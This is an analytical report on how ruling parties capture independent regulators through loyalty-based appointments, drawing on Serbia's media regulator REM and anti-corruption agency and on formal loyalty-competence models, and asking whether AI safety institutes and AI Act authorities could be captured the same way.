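# Loyalty-Based Appointments and the Independence of AI Safety Bodies: Evidence from the Western Balkans and Beyond

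## What clientelist capture is, and which AI bodies could suffer it

Clientelism is the exchange of jobs, contracts or favours for political support, usually through a lasting network of patrons and clients. A party that relies on such exchanges needs posts to give away, and some of the most useful are in institutions that are independent by law, such as media regulators and anti-corruption agencies. Ruling parties in the Western Balkans have filled many of these posts with people who owe them their careers, gaining the use of the institutions' legal powers. Since 2023, governments have been setting up expert public bodies that test advanced AI models, advise ministers, enforce AI law or write technical standards. The staff and members of these bodies are also appointed. Judging whether a party could take one over in the same way first requires a clear account of how this happened in the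 Balkans, which scholars describe in overlapping and sometimes conflicting terms.

### Clientelism, patronage and capture

In the book *Clientelism*, Trantidis (2025) defines the practice as politicians (patrons) giving benefits to clients who agree to support them in return. A vote is the least a client can offer. Votes are secret, and no party can afford to buy a majority one job at a time. A party can easily see who campaigns for it, donates to it and praises it in public, so the substantial benefits tend to go to those people. Hicken's (2011) review article, also titled *Clientelism*, finds four elements in many definitions: a personal tie, often through brokers; a deal in which each side delivers only because the other does; a difference in rank; and repetition, which distinguishes a client from a driver who bribes a policeman once.

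"Patronage" has no settled meaning. Trantidis uses it as a synonym for clientelism, while Hicken notes that some scholars use it only for the trade of public jobs for support, which makes it one type of clientelism. Kopecký, Meyer Sahling and colleagues, in *Party Patronage in Contemporary Democracies*, use it more broadly and neutrally for the power of parties to appoint people to public posts, whatever the motive and however able the person. Their definition is the best one for judging AI bodies because it doesn't imply that anyone has abused this power.

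State capture occurs when a private or party network controls public institutions and uses their legal powers for its own ends. Earlier accounts described firms buying the laws they wanted. Zúñiga (2020), in *Examining State Capture*, a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, argues that in the Western Balkans political parties and the client networks that sustain them drive capture from inside the state, seeking power as well as money. Clientelist capture is this party-driven form of state capture, achieved by filling an institution's posts with the ruling party's clients. Company capture occurs when regulated firms have enough influence over a public body to make it serve them instead of the public.

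Suppose a small country has an AI Testing Agency, whose five-member board decides which diagnostic software hospitals may buy. The ruling party gives a driver's job there to a man who has put up its posters at three elections and will do so again at the next. This is clientelism, but it doesn't affect the tests. The health minister then gives a vacant board seat to a capable engineer who shares the party's wish to get AI into hospitals quickly. This is patronage in the broad sense, and quite possibly a good appointment. Later the party gives the other four seats to loyal campaigners who would lose a salary, or a spouse's ministry job, if they displeased it. The board begins to approve software from a firm the party treasurer owns and to reject software from rival firms. The agency has now suffered clientelist capture, and if the same network also controls the court that hears the rivals'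 appeal, the problem extends well beyond the agency.

An agency can also suffer company capture, which needs no political party. The biggest software firm supplies the agency's test cases, lends it staff and hires its inspectors when they leave, and the board approves that firm's products out of habit. Patients can end up with the same bad software as under clientelist capture, but a rule against party members on the board would not help them.

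Real cases are less clear-cut because a firm can itself be a client. Trantidis observes that a regulator may be captured through a clientelist deal, in which a rich company funds a campaign and later receives favourable policy, and that such a client may have more bargaining power than the politician. A decision that pleases a company therefore does not show who improperly influenced the body. To establish that, one has to find out whether the firm went through a politician and what the politician received.

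### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is legal protection from political direction, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal and a separate budget. Actual independence is how far a body in practice decides without direction from politicians or firms. The board members of the invented agency might have six-year terms and be almost impossible to dismiss. This protects members who want to act independently, but does little to stop a member from favouring the party in the hope of getting a better job from it when her term ends.

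*Rule of law and democracy in the Western Balkans* (2020) describes a "democratic façade" across the region, in which clientelism operates behind elections and constitutional checks and balances. Re-engage, a research project on democracy in the EU's neighbourhood, traces this pattern to nineteenth-century state-building, which produced institutions that were democratic in form but often clientelist in function. A ruling party that controls parliament can also change the legal protections themselves. Zúñiga examined "tailor-made laws", including a type designed to remove unwanted officials or install wanted ones.

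A body can also be more independent in practice than it is on paper. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of a government department and so has little formal independence, but its staff could still publish what they find if ministers choose not to interfere. That freedom would depend on the ministers' restraint, and their successors might not show the same restraint.

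### The Western Balkans

The Western Balkan countries are Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia, all of which hope to join the European Union. Long rule by one party is common there. The Serbian Progressive Party (SNS) governed Serbia for 14 years until it lost the election of 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Serbia's Vucic concedes election defeat as student-led movement claims victory* (2026). Montenegro's Democratic Party of Socialists held power for about three decades, until 2020. VMRO-DPMNE led North Macedonia from 2006 to 2017 and returned to power in 2024, the Democratic Party of Kosovo sat in every government from 2008 to 2020, and Albania's Socialist Party took office in 2013 and won a fourth term in 2025. Bosnia and Herzegovina has no single equivalent, because separate parties dominate among Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. The European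 Commission's *A credible enlargement perspective for and enhanced EU engagement* (2018) said all six countries showed "clear elements of state capture", citing links with organised crime, corruption at all levels of government, a strong entanglement of public and private interests, and political control of the media. *Rule of law and democracy in the Western Balkans* points out that this was blunter than the Commission's usual technocratic tone. Transparency International's *The Western Balkans* attributes the change partly to Poland and Hungary, where governments had turned illiberal after accession, when the EU has few good ways to respond.

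### The AI bodies

AI safety institutes are publicly funded bodies that test advanced models and advise government on their risks. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, studied the earliest three, in the UK, the US and Japan, and found that they were technical government institutions with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. They mainly evaluate models, for instance by testing whether one could help someone mount a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon, and they also publish research and draft guidelines. A company about to launch a model benefits if the evaluation finds no problems or comes late. A government benefits if the institute stays quiet about a national champion on which it has staked its reputation, or raises the alarm about a firm it wants to punish. But the institutes give a party few jobs and little money to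 hand out. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026) had about a dozen staff and $10 million, which is too little to support a network of clients, although with so few people a change of director might be enough to change the work. Critics at the time worried more about industry, whose close relations with the institutes were productive but, as Araujo and colleagues noted, might affect the institutes' impartiality.

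Advisory and oversight boards are panels of outside experts who counsel ministers or review an agency's work. They issue recommendations and warnings, which officials are usually free to ignore. The EU's AI Act, for example, provides for a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to dangerous models. Ministers benefit when a board agrees with what they have already decided, and companies benefit when it finds no cause for concern. Seats are often part-time, so few members depend on them for income, but a party can still use the standing and access they bring as rewards.

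Each EU member state must name supervisory authorities to enforce the AI Act, and they can demand documents from firms, order a system off the market and impose fines. For general-purpose models, the EU AI Office enforces the Act, and Araujo and colleagues judged its mandate much broader and stronger than that of the first institutes. Any firm under investigation would like a lenient authority. A ruling party could use one to go easy on a donor, to harass the owner of a hostile newspaper, or to overlook the face-recognition system its own police have bought. Of all the AI bodies, supervisory authorities most resemble a media regulator such as Serbia's REM. Western Balkan countries may end up with such authorities themselves, because they must adopt EU law and build the institutions it requires before they can join.

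Standards committees write technical standards, and most of their members are experts sent by companies and national standards bodies. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the officially recognised European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. A vague clause on testing can therefore save every firm in the industry money, which gives firms an obvious motive to influence the text. A party leader has less to offer the experts, because their employers pay their salaries.

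### Four signs of clientelist capture

Evidence from the Balkans and from AI bodies can go through the same test, which has four parts.

1. *Loyalty decides the choice.* Competence is no defence here. The experts whom Kopecký and colleagues interviewed reported that parties like their appointees to be loyal and professionally able at once, so a doctorate on the CV settles nothing. Better evidence is a stronger candidate passed over, or a job description rewritten around one person.

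2. *The appointee depends on the patron for a career or income.* This is where the difference in rank and the repetition in Hicken's list come in. The question to ask is what the person would lose by one disobedient vote. A professor with a permanent chair to return to would lose little. Someone whose every job since university has come through the party could lose nearly everything.

3. *The appointment belongs to a wider exchange of posts for support.* Trantidis imagines a country, Politica, in which union leaders instruct their members to vote for the governing party and receive seats on the boards of state companies. The patron's criterion, a formula Trantidis takes from the political scientist Susan Stokes, is "did you (will you) support me?"

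4. *The body's output shifts in the patron's favour.* To establish this one needs the decisions from before the appointment, or decisions on similar cases with a different beneficiary. If nothing in the output has moved, the party has found work for its friends and captured nothing.

The exchange is the hardest of these to prove, because both sides keep it quiet. *The third wave of studies on clientelism in Latin America* discusses a 2020 review by Allen Hicken and Noah Nathan, who complained that scholars often describe practices that do not fit their own definitions, and that the recent literature leaves the impression that clearly conditional, repeated deals are very rare. Indirect evidence helps a little. The SNS had around 750,000 members, more than a tenth of the population, and Džihić (2026), in *The 2026 Parliamentary Elections in Serbia*, calls it a massive machine for distributing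 jobs. A party of that size makes an exchange of posts for support likely, but does not show that any particular official got a seat that way.

### Why political control alone is politicisation

Clientelist capture is different from what is usually called politicisation, which Moynihan, in *Administrative Backsliding Accompanies Democratic Backsliding*, describes as basing civil service personnel decisions on party ties, personal connections or ideology instead of merit. Politicisation can do serious damage without clientelism. A government may appoint loyal people to an agency and see the agency's decisions move its way, even though none of the appointees depends on a patron and nobody has traded a post for support.

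The survey by Kopecký and colleagues shows how common party appointments are. They collected the judgements of 947 experts in 22 countries between 2006 and 2014 and scored each country from 0, where parties appoint nobody, to 1, where they appoint everywhere and at every level. The average was 0.43, with the United Kingdom at 0.09 and the Dominican Republic at 0.98. Agencies and commissions outside the ministries scored 0.39, compared with 0.54 for the ministries, so distance from a minister protects them only partly. The most common motive was to control policy, but in the countries where parties appointed most widely, rewarding supporters was also important. The sample did not include the United States or any of the six Western Balkan states.

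*Party Patronage East and West*, which compares 12 Western European countries with four post-communist ones, bears more directly on the distinction. It finds extensive party appointment in all parts of the continent. The post-communist cases stood out because appointments there seemed directly linked to clientelism and corruption, and because parties attached so much importance to political loyalty. The number of posts a party can fill is thus a poor guide to capture, and what the party gets in return for them matters more.

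Some political control is democratically justified. Voters elect a government to change policy, and it can hardly do so through officials who oppose it. An AI institute that turns from long-term risks to national security after an election may be carrying out a policy that the winners announced. Its director can defend the change in public and, if she believes in the policy, can refuse unrelated requests from the minister, such as a clean report for a friend's company. A client is badly placed to refuse because his loyalty is to a patron rather than to the policy. Clientelist capture is also harder to reverse than politicisation. A new minister can change a politicised agency's course by appointing a new head, but a client network runs through many institutions at once. Džihić warns that the power structures of the SNS years will not vanish overnight just because the party lost an election.

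Politicisation is still unsafe, because burying a warning about a dangerous model is just as bad for the public when the person who buries it is sincere. The line between politicisation and clientelist capture is also blurred in practice, especially in the United States, where, as Moynihan notes, political influence over federal personnel has long been greater than in other advanced democracies. An American appointee whom the president can dismiss, and who hopes for a better post in the same administration, already depends on a patron to some degree. Trantidis would go further and call political competition in the US structurally clientelist, but on a broad definition that includes campaign donors and business lobbies. For a single seat at an AI body, it is fairer to use a narrower test based on what the appointee, or the people behind the appointment, gave for the post and what would have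 happened if they had stopped giving it.

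## Formal models of why governments appoint loyalists

A minister filling a post may have to choose between the most capable candidate and the one most likely to do as she wishes. Economists and political scientists have modeled this choice mathematically, some for elected legislatures and others for dictators. Their models provide reasons for appointing a loyalist that are unrelated to rewarding supporters.

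### The ally principle and its reversal

The ally principle says that politicians give more discretion to officials who share their goals. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, calls it well established and cites work by Bendor, Glazer and Hammond and by Huber and Shipan. To see why it might hold, suppose policy outcomes lie on a line, with the minister's preferred outcome at 0 and the official's at a distance *d*. The outcome of any rule is the rule plus a shock that only the official can foresee, with mean zero and variance σ². The minister's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 0. If she writes the rule herself, she sets it at 0 and her expected loss is σ². If she leaves it to the official, he corrects for the shock and gets his preferred outcome, so her loss is *d*². She should therefore delegate whenever *d* is smaller than σ,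 and if she can choose the official, she should choose the one with the smallest *d*.

The shock stands for everything that can make a rule's effect differ from the one intended. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) gives the example of compulsory automatic seatbelts, which may do little good if drivers disconnect them or drive more aggressively because they feel safer. For advanced AI, σ is large. Few ministers can judge whether a safety test measures what it should, so even a minister who distrusts her experts has reason to leave the decision to them.

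In *Politics, Delegation, and Bureaucracy*, Huber and Shipan (2009) survey this research and identify four recurring arguments. Two concern uncertainty about results and disagreement over goals. The other two, as Gersen explains, concern the choice of controls and the fear of losing office. A legislature that can easily overturn an agency's decisions has less need to restrict the agency in advance. Politicians who expect to lose power may try to stop their successors from changing a policy, for instance by handing it to an insulated board. A ruling party that has already filled such a board has the same reason to make its members hard to dismiss.

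Under the ally principle, a minister takes an official's views as given and decides how much freedom to allow. Ennser-Jedenastik starts instead with an agency that the law has already made independent, whose head the minister may still choose. The less she can instruct the agency, the more she gains from having an ally in charge. She also has reason to appoint an ally because voters may blame her for the agency's failures, even those she had no power to prevent. Independence could instead discourage loyalist appointments, by taking the choice away from any one minister or by persuading her that a trusted regulator is more useful than an obedient one, but Ennser-Jedenastik's data from Western Europe support the prediction that it encourages them.

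Sometimes a minister does better by appointing someone who disagrees with her. Gersen reports Bendor and Meirowitz's result that, when officials have to work to become experts, those whose views differ from the politician's are more likely to make the effort. A minister who believes AI models are safe might therefore learn more from a sceptic. Ennser-Jedenastik notes that a politician may even want an appointee more extreme than herself, to offset pressure from organised interests. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* models politicians delegating to an institution whose members have differing preferences. In that model, hierarchy alone is enough to undercut the ally principle.

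### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. A minister must choose between an expert and a loyalist to run a testing agency. Her payoff is *V* × competence + *C* × compliance, where *V* is how much she values good work and *C* is how much she values getting her way. The expert's competence is 0.9 and the loyalist's is 0.5. Compliance depends on whether the minister can give the agency orders.

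| | Expert's compliance | Loyalist's compliance | Loyalist wins if *C*/*V* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister cannot give orders | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2/3 |
| Minister can give orders | 0.90 | 0.95 | 8 |

The threshold is the gap in competence divided by the gap in compliance. It is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, without orders and 0.4/0.05, or 8, with them.

If a minister cares equally about both (*V* = *C* = 1) and can give orders, the expert is worth 1.80 to her and the loyalist 1.45, so she appoints the expert. If she cannot give orders, the values fall to 1.20 and 1.40, and she appoints the loyalist. A law that forbids her to instruct the agency but leaves her the power of appointment could therefore produce a worse director who is just as obedient as the old one. This assumes that orders work almost as well on the expert as on the loyalist. If experts ignored orders, she would appoint the loyalist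 with or without the law.

### Why able people are harder to control

The example takes it for granted that the expert complies less. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first model of why this might be so in autocracies. In their "Dictators and Their Viziers", a dictator faces an outside enemy, and his vizier, or chief minister, may defect to it. A more competent vizier is better able to tell when the dictator is weak. Suppose the enemy would win one time in five. A vizier who cannot tell when that will happen does best to stay loyal, because betrayal usually fails, while one who can tell will defect in that fifth of cases. Dictators therefore tend to prefer less competent viziers, especially when they are weak relative to the enemy. In a later model, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression makes the problem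 worse, because a ruler who represses his opponents has more to lose if he falls and so values loyalty even more.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models how subordinates' job prospects under a later ruler affect their loyalty to the current one. In each period, a subordinate does a job such as running economic policy and chooses how loyal to be, and that loyalty determines the dictator's chance of staying in power. If the dictator falls, a later ruler may hire the subordinate. In the model, less competent subordinates are more loyal because they have more to lose from a change of ruler. Dictators who value performance hire more competent people and lose power sooner. Dictators who care more about the future, or gain less from competence, are more likely to choose less competent subordinates.

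This is close to the second sign of clientelist capture, dependence on a patron for a career or income. It also suggests how a party could avoid the trade-off between competence and obedience. If the party controls most of the good professional jobs in a country, an able official who falls out with it has no better job to go to, and so has a reason to obey.

Both arguments can hold without a dictator, and *La Cordata* (Dessein and Garicano, 2025) applies similar reasoning to elections. A leader's follower receives a prize, such as a government job, only if the team wins. A talented follower can also quit during the campaign for a job elsewhere. After bad news, she stays only if the prize multiplied by the chance of winning is worth at least as much as the outside job. If the outside job is worth 40% of the prize, she leaves once the chance falls below 40%. A less skilled follower has no such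 job to go to and stays. Leaders therefore prefer loyalists when talented people have better outside options, when skill adds little to the chance of winning, or when polls predict the result well. Bonuses do not solve the problem, because one large enough to keep a talented follower after bad news may cost more than she is worth.

The models differ on when loyalty matters most. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a weak ruler is more likely to choose someone mediocre. In Dessein and Garicano's, loyalists have the greatest advantage in close contests. When one side has a large enough lead, both sides hire for talent, the favourite because its staff have little reason to quit and the underdog because it is gambling on good news. Gehlbach describes a newer model, written with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the threat comes from the subordinate himself. Rulers in that model generally avoid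 both the very incompetent and the very competent, so a preference for loyalty does not mean hiring the least able candidate. More able rulers also accept more able deputies.

### What the models imply for AI testing

AI researchers have unusually good outside options. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch ’Em All?* mentions nine-figure pay packages for star researchers and reports of companies paying elite scientists to do nothing for a year to keep them from joining a rival. Few government testers could earn that much, but a good one who refuses an improper request can probably find better-paid work, so a minister has little to threaten her with.

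The shortage of skills gives experts good outside options, which makes them less compliant and a loyalist more attractive. But it also means that the available loyalists may know very little about AI, which makes them less attractive. If the best available loyalist in the worked example had a competence of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the threshold without orders would rise from 2/3 to about 1.17. If the party could find a loyal expert with a competence of 0.8, the threshold would fall to about 0.17, and almost any minister who cared about control would appoint that person. The scarcity of loyal experts in AI therefore gives testing bodies some protection.

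The protection is weaker if governments don't need good testers. *Loyalty and Competence*, an empirical test of several such theories on public agencies, found highly competent officials in agencies with few private-sector contacts and in powerful agencies. AI safety institutes have close relations with industry and no regulatory powers, so both findings suggest they are less likely to have highly competent officials.

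Governments also have good reason to want control over an AI safety body, since a bad test result can embarrass them and lower a company's share price. Ennser-Jedenastik's *Credibility vs. Control* describes a Portuguese case with similar stakes. In December 2006 the socialist government limited a rise in electricity network tariffs to 6%, although the independent energy regulator had proposed allowing up to 16%. The regulator's head resigned in protest, and the government dismissed him at once to stop him appearing before a parliamentary committee. Shares in the partly state-owned power company rose by 2.4%. Two weeks later the government replaced him with an economics professor who had been a state secretary in earlier socialist cabinets. The professor was both qualified and close to the party, a combination that would be harder to find in AI.

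The formula also assumes that the minister wants good work. She may prefer not to know that a model her government has bought for its hospitals is unsafe. Competence is then a drawback, so *V* is negative and she appoints the loyalist even if she places no value on compliance.

If the reversed ally principle is right, the bodies with the strongest legal protection are not necessarily the safest. Ministers have more reason to install a loyalist at a supervisory authority they may not instruct than at the UK's AI Security Institute, which they can already direct. The difference is probably smaller than in the worked example because technical work is hard to direct. A minister can order the institute to withhold a report, but she cannot easily check whether an unwilling expert has run the tests as she asked.

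The models do not show how likely any of this is, because nobody can observe a minister's *V* and *C* directly and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times article by a co-author of the viziers paper, describes that paper's model as a "toy model", comparable to the simple model of the atom in school physics and often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts. The models also do not show why a minister made a particular appointment. Politicisation, clientelist capture and company capture can all lead to the same appointment, and only records of what the people involved said, received and did can distinguish them.

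### The democratic argument and the reply

In the models, the minister wants control for herself, while defenders of political appointment argue that she needs it to do what voters elected her to do. Ennser-Jedenastik sets out this view, known as party government, drawing on the political scientists Richard Rose, Richard Katz and Peter Mair. Parties offer voters clear alternatives, the winners decide policy, and voters judge them on the results at the next election. That judgement is fair only if the winners could affect the results. Ministers cannot administer everything themselves and often lack the expertise to try, so they need officials who will carry out their programme. Rose's condition was that ministers can "secure compliance to their own directives from a massive but passive bureaucracy", and one way to do this is to put party members in senior posts. On this view, an official who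 blocks the programme is overruling the voters. Mair regarded the spread of independent agencies as a threat to democratic legitimacy.

Some favouritism may be efficient. *Optimal Patronage* (Drugov, 2025) models an organisation in which senior staff can bias promotions towards their own group, which might be a political faction or people who care about public service. In the model, some bias can be optimal, whether the aim is to make junior staff work harder or to shift the senior ranks towards a preferred group.

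Supporters of independent agencies reply that a government with control over everything cannot make believable promises. The argument goes back to the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. If everyone can see that a government will later have reasons to abandon a policy it has announced, firms and investors act on what they expect it to do, and the policy fails from the start. After a privatisation, for example, new companies will not invest if they think ministers will favour the former state monopoly. Unless its preferences will stay the same, a government has to give up the power to break its word, usually by delegating the decision to a body it cannot instruct.

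Central banks are the standard example. Inflation tends to be lower where they are independent, but Ennser-Jedenastik describes the results as quite mixed, varying widely between countries and periods. A regulator's success is harder to measure than inflation, and it is largely unclear whether formal independence directly improves an agency's performance.

The commitment problem seems to apply to AI testing. A government may promise to publish every company's results, then change its mind when a national champion fails. A company that expects this has less reason to spend money on safety, and foreign buyers have less reason to trust the tests it passes. Even the government would therefore benefit from a tester it could not silence. Appointing a loyalist removes this benefit once outsiders notice, but until then the government can have the credibility of an independent body while informally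 controlling it. Ennser-Jedenastik thinks some politicians may see this combination as the best available, and it closely resembles the "democratic façade" in the Western Balkans.

Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different decisions. Elected politicians should decide which dangers a country tests for and how much risk it accepts in return for better medicine or faster growth. Whether a particular model helped a tester design a pathogen is a question of fact, and winning an election doesn't give anyone the right to change the answer. But at a small institute, one director may decide both what to test and what to publish, so a minister who appoints an ally to influence what is tested also gains influence over what is published.

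## Serbia's media regulator and anti-corruption agency, 2012 to 2026

The models predict that a party barred from giving orders to an agency will care more about who runs it. Serbia is a good place to test this because ministers may not instruct REM, the country's broadcasting regulator, but parliament, where the SNS led the majority until October 2026, elects all nine members of its Council.

### Nine seats and how parliament fills them

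REM awards national television licences and supervises how stations cover election campaigns. It can punish a station with anything from a warning to the loss of its licence. Its Council appoints the management board of RTS, the public broadcaster. Oslobođenje's *REM dobio predsednika* (2026), a reprinted BBC report, dates the body to July 2003, when it was called the Republic Broadcasting Agency. It took its present name in 2014.

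The media law is meant to stop any one party from choosing the regulator's members. Universities nominate candidates for one seat and the councils of Serbia's national minorities for another. Other seats go to nominees of churches, broadcasters, journalists' associations, artists, and organisations that defend free expression or children. Until 2023 a committee of parliament and the assembly of the province of Vojvodina could also nominate candidates. A new law ended that right and let the ombudsman and two other independent officials jointly nominate candidates for one seat. Each group of nominators puts forward two candidates, and parliament elects one of them.

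The 2023 law ended politicians' right to nominate Council members, which made the Council more independent on paper, but MPs kept control of the procedure. Because anyone can found an association, parliament's committee for culture and information decides which ones genuinely defend free expression or children and may therefore nominate. The ruling parties hold a majority on that committee. In the search that began in late 2024, journalists' associations complained that the committee had called for nominations late and was admitting nominators with little record in the field. If enough such groups enter a category, they can legally outvote the older organisations and send parliament two candidates friendly to the ruling parties.

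Parliament can also reject both candidates for a seat. In November 2025, neither candidate for the minority councils' seat won a majority, and the seat was still empty more than a year later.

An empty seat makes it easier to stop the Council from acting. The Council needs six votes to elect its president, so blocking the choice takes four members on a full Council of nine but only three when there are eight. On ordinary questions, eight members can split four to four, and a tie means the Council takes no action. A party that wants the regulator to leave friendly stations alone can therefore succeed with four members and one vacancy, without holding a majority of the seats.

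The SNS inherited an appointment procedure that a parliamentary majority could already manipulate. In 2003, two members of the first Council resigned over irregularities in the election of three colleagues.

### Licences and election coverage

Irion, Ledger and colleagues (2017) compared REM's legal protection with its practice in *The Independence and Functioning of the Regulatory Authority for Electronic Media in Serbia*, a study for the Council of Europe. They used the INDIREG method, which assesses a regulator's status and powers, its finances, the autonomy and expertise of its decision-makers, and its accountability, both in law and in practice. The study found that REM had substantial legal guarantees but much less independence in practice, partly because parliament failed to fill vacant seats. This is good evidence of a gap between formal and actual independence, but weaker evidence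 of clientelist capture, because a regulator can be passive out of fear, lack of money or habit as well as loyalty.

The licence decisions of July 2022 are harder to explain by passivity. REM awarded four eight-year national television licences, all to the stations that already held them, Pink, Happy, Prva and B92. All four stations' news coverage was friendly to the government, and critics pointed out that Pink and Happy had repeatedly broken broadcasting rules. REM then advertised a fifth licence, which stations critical of the government wanted, but had still not awarded it years later. Oslobođenje reports that REM and government representatives have denied that the SNS controls the regulator.

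REM might have made the same licensing decision under the influence of the big broadcasters, with no party involved. The four brands, or their direct predecessors, had been on national television since well before the SNS came to power, and regulators in many countries tend to renew incumbents' licences.

The ownership of two of the stations also gives some reason to suspect a party. In late 2018 Telekom Srbija, a state-controlled telecoms company, bought a cable operator for roughly €190 million. Weeks later the seller, whose brother was an SNS official in the city of Niš, bought Prva and B92 for a similar sum. Telekom presented its purchase as a commercial move against its main competitor. If critics are right that the two deals were linked, public money helped a friend of the party buy two national stations, whose licences REM later renewed. That would fit Trantidis's account of a firm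 as a client. But nobody has produced an agreement between the owner and the party, or one that includes the members of REM's Council.

The main complaint about REM's role in election coverage is that it did too little. During the 2017 presidential campaign, it chose to act only on complaints rather than monitor the stations systematically. The European Parliament later criticised it for not supervising the media promptly during the 2023 elections, and for reacting too weakly to hate speech and breaches of the law and journalistic standards. In its 2025 report on Serbia, the European Commission expressed serious concern about REM's independence.

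### Eight members out of nine, 2024 to 2026

The old Council's term ran out in late 2024. That November the canopy of the railway station in Novi Sad collapsed and killed 16 people. Students led the mass protests that followed, and REM became one of their grievances. Some candidates for the new Council withdrew in 2025, calling the selection opaque and illegal. In April students blockaded the buildings of RTS for two weeks, demanding that it report objectively and obey the law. The blockade led to the cancellation of the nominations, and the search began again.

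On 12 November 2025 parliament, where the SNS had a majority, elected eight of the Council's nine members. Four of them became known as the independents: Rodoljub Šabić (a former commissioner for access to public information), Dubravka Valić Nedeljković (a media scholar), Ira Prodanov Krajišnik and Mileva Malešić. They resigned on 19 December, before the Council had begun work, alleging political manipulation of the vote on the minority councils' seat.

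The other four members could not form a working Council without the four who had resigned, and the EU had made a working Council a condition for Serbia's further progress towards membership. On 25 June 2026 parliament's committee invited the four who had resigned to take up their posts. It also suspended the search for a ninth member until after the minority council elections in November. According to *Olivera Zekić predviđa formiranje novog Saveta REM-a početkom naredne sedmice* (2026), Zekić, who had led the previous Council, expected a stalemate because parliament would not choose the ninth member until December or January.

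Parliament removed the last obstacle on 10 July by adopting an "authentic interpretation", a binding statement of what its own law means, of an article of the media law. The majority held that the resignations had never taken legal effect. *Članovi Saveta REM-a koji su podneli ostavke preuzeće učešće u radu* (2026) reports that the four then announced they would take their seats. A legislature that can void a resignation months later has considerable power over who sits on an independent body, though here the SNS majority used that power to bring its critics back.

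The Council met on 20 July, 30 July and 1 September, and failed each time to elect a president. After the second attempt, *REM i dalje bez predsednika* (2026), from the weekly Vreme, described the deadlock as expected because observers considered the remaining four members favourable to the authorities. The third session had two rounds of voting. In the second round, Valić Nedeljković and Miloš Garić, who was one of those four members, received four votes each (*Ni danas nije izabran predsednik Saveta REM-a*, 2026).

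An election campaign had meanwhile started, and REM began monitoring coverage of it on 10 September. Šabić objected that the Council had held neither a formal session nor a preliminary meeting about how to do this, and asked how REM had chosen the stations. According to Mašina's earlier report on his complaint, linked in its *Izabran novi predsednik Saveta REM-a* (2026), the list included K1 as well as N1 and Nova S, which are known for criticising the SNS government, but left out Informer and Kurir, which belong to the pro-government tabloid press.

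Mašina also published an analysis by BIRODI, a Serbian research group. It found that early in the campaign, RTS gave President Aleksandar Vučić by far the most airtime and gave none to the Student List, the protest movement's slate of candidates.

The deadlock over the presidency ended on 22 September, when all eight members voted for Stevica Smederevac, with Prodanov Krajišnik as deputy. Smederevac, then 65, had spent more than 25 years in public broadcasting and over 13 in REM's services, where he had been assistant director since 2024. He promised that the Council would strictly follow the law.

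Nine days later the four independents wrote to the EU, the Council of Europe and the OSCE, whose observers were monitoring the election. Novi magazin's *Četvoro članova Saveta REM-a pisalo EU, OEBS-u i Savetu Evrope* prints the letter, in which they called the Council "formally constituted, in substance blocked". They wrote that they had returned despite documented questions about several colleagues' independence and possible conflicts of interest. *Četiri člana pisala međunarodnoj zajednici* (2026) adds that they saw direct political influence in events at REM. The four were one side in the dispute and had just helped to elect the president, but the Council's eight members could still split evenly on everything else. On 17 October the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna's *Formalno okončana blokada REM-a u Srbiji, ali kontrola režima ostaje* (2026) also reported that the blockade continued, because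 people under the regime's control made up half the Council.

### The anti-corruption agency and acting managers

Serbia's Anti-Corruption Agency began work in 2010. It checks officials' declarations of assets, rules on conflicts of interest and supervises party funding, so any party hiding violations would benefit from a lenient director. A board appointed the director after a public competition, and parliament elected the board's members from the nominees of several institutions, including the courts, the bar and journalists' associations. This made the director more distant from ministers than the decision-makers at REM, whom parliament elects directly.

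In January 2018 the board chose Dragan Sikimić as director. Investigative journalists reported that he had been a member of the SNS and had donated money to it. The law barred the director from belonging to a party while in office, but not from having belonged to one before. The formal answer to critics was that an independent board had chosen him. This is true, but it doesn't explain how a former donor came to supervise the finances of the party he had supported, or establish whether the board would have chosen him under a different government.

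A law that took effect in September 2020 renamed Serbia's anti-corruption agency the Agency for Prevention of Corruption and had parliament elect its director after a competition run by the justice ministry. This made it clearer who was responsible for the appointment, but it also gave the ruling majority a direct say in a choice it had previously influenced only through the agency's board.

Elsewhere in the state, the SNS governments often avoided permanent appointments. A minister can appoint an acting manager without a competition, who is meant to serve only until the competition is over. The law on public companies limits an acting director to one year and forbids a second appointment. Yet Milorad Grčić, an SNS official from the Belgrade municipality of Obrenovac, ran the state power company EPS as acting director from 2016 until early 2022, when he left after serious breakdowns at the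 country's largest power plant. The European Commission has also complained for years that the senior civil service has too many acting managers.

Governments responded by promising to complete the competitions, and slow procedures and low public salaries probably did cause some of the delay. But leaving acting directors in place suits a patron, because one whose legal time limit has passed stays only as long as the government allows, while a director with a fixed term can disappoint the minister and keep the job until the term ends. Anyone assessing an AI body should therefore ask whether its head is permanent or acting, because protection against dismissal does little if the government never appoints anyone who has it.

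### The evidence for the four signs

The case that loyalty decided the choice of REM's members rests on inference. Vreme counted four members as friendly to the authorities, but that count reflects their reputation. The even vote of 1 September shows that the Council has two blocs, but not why the members of either voted together, since the independents also voted as one. Smederevac, who has had a long career in broadcasting, could plausibly have been chosen on merit. The SNS majority also elected four people who later accused it of manipulation, which a party choosing only for loyalty would not have done. Perhaps the protests and the EU's demands had made a fully loyal Council too damaging politically, and four friendly members with an empty ninth seat were enough. That explanation fits the events, but no one in the SNS has confirmed it.

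The evidence on Sikimić is more specific, because reporters found a party membership and a donation. These establish a tie to the party, but they do not show that the tie outweighed his qualifications or that the board passed over a stronger candidate.

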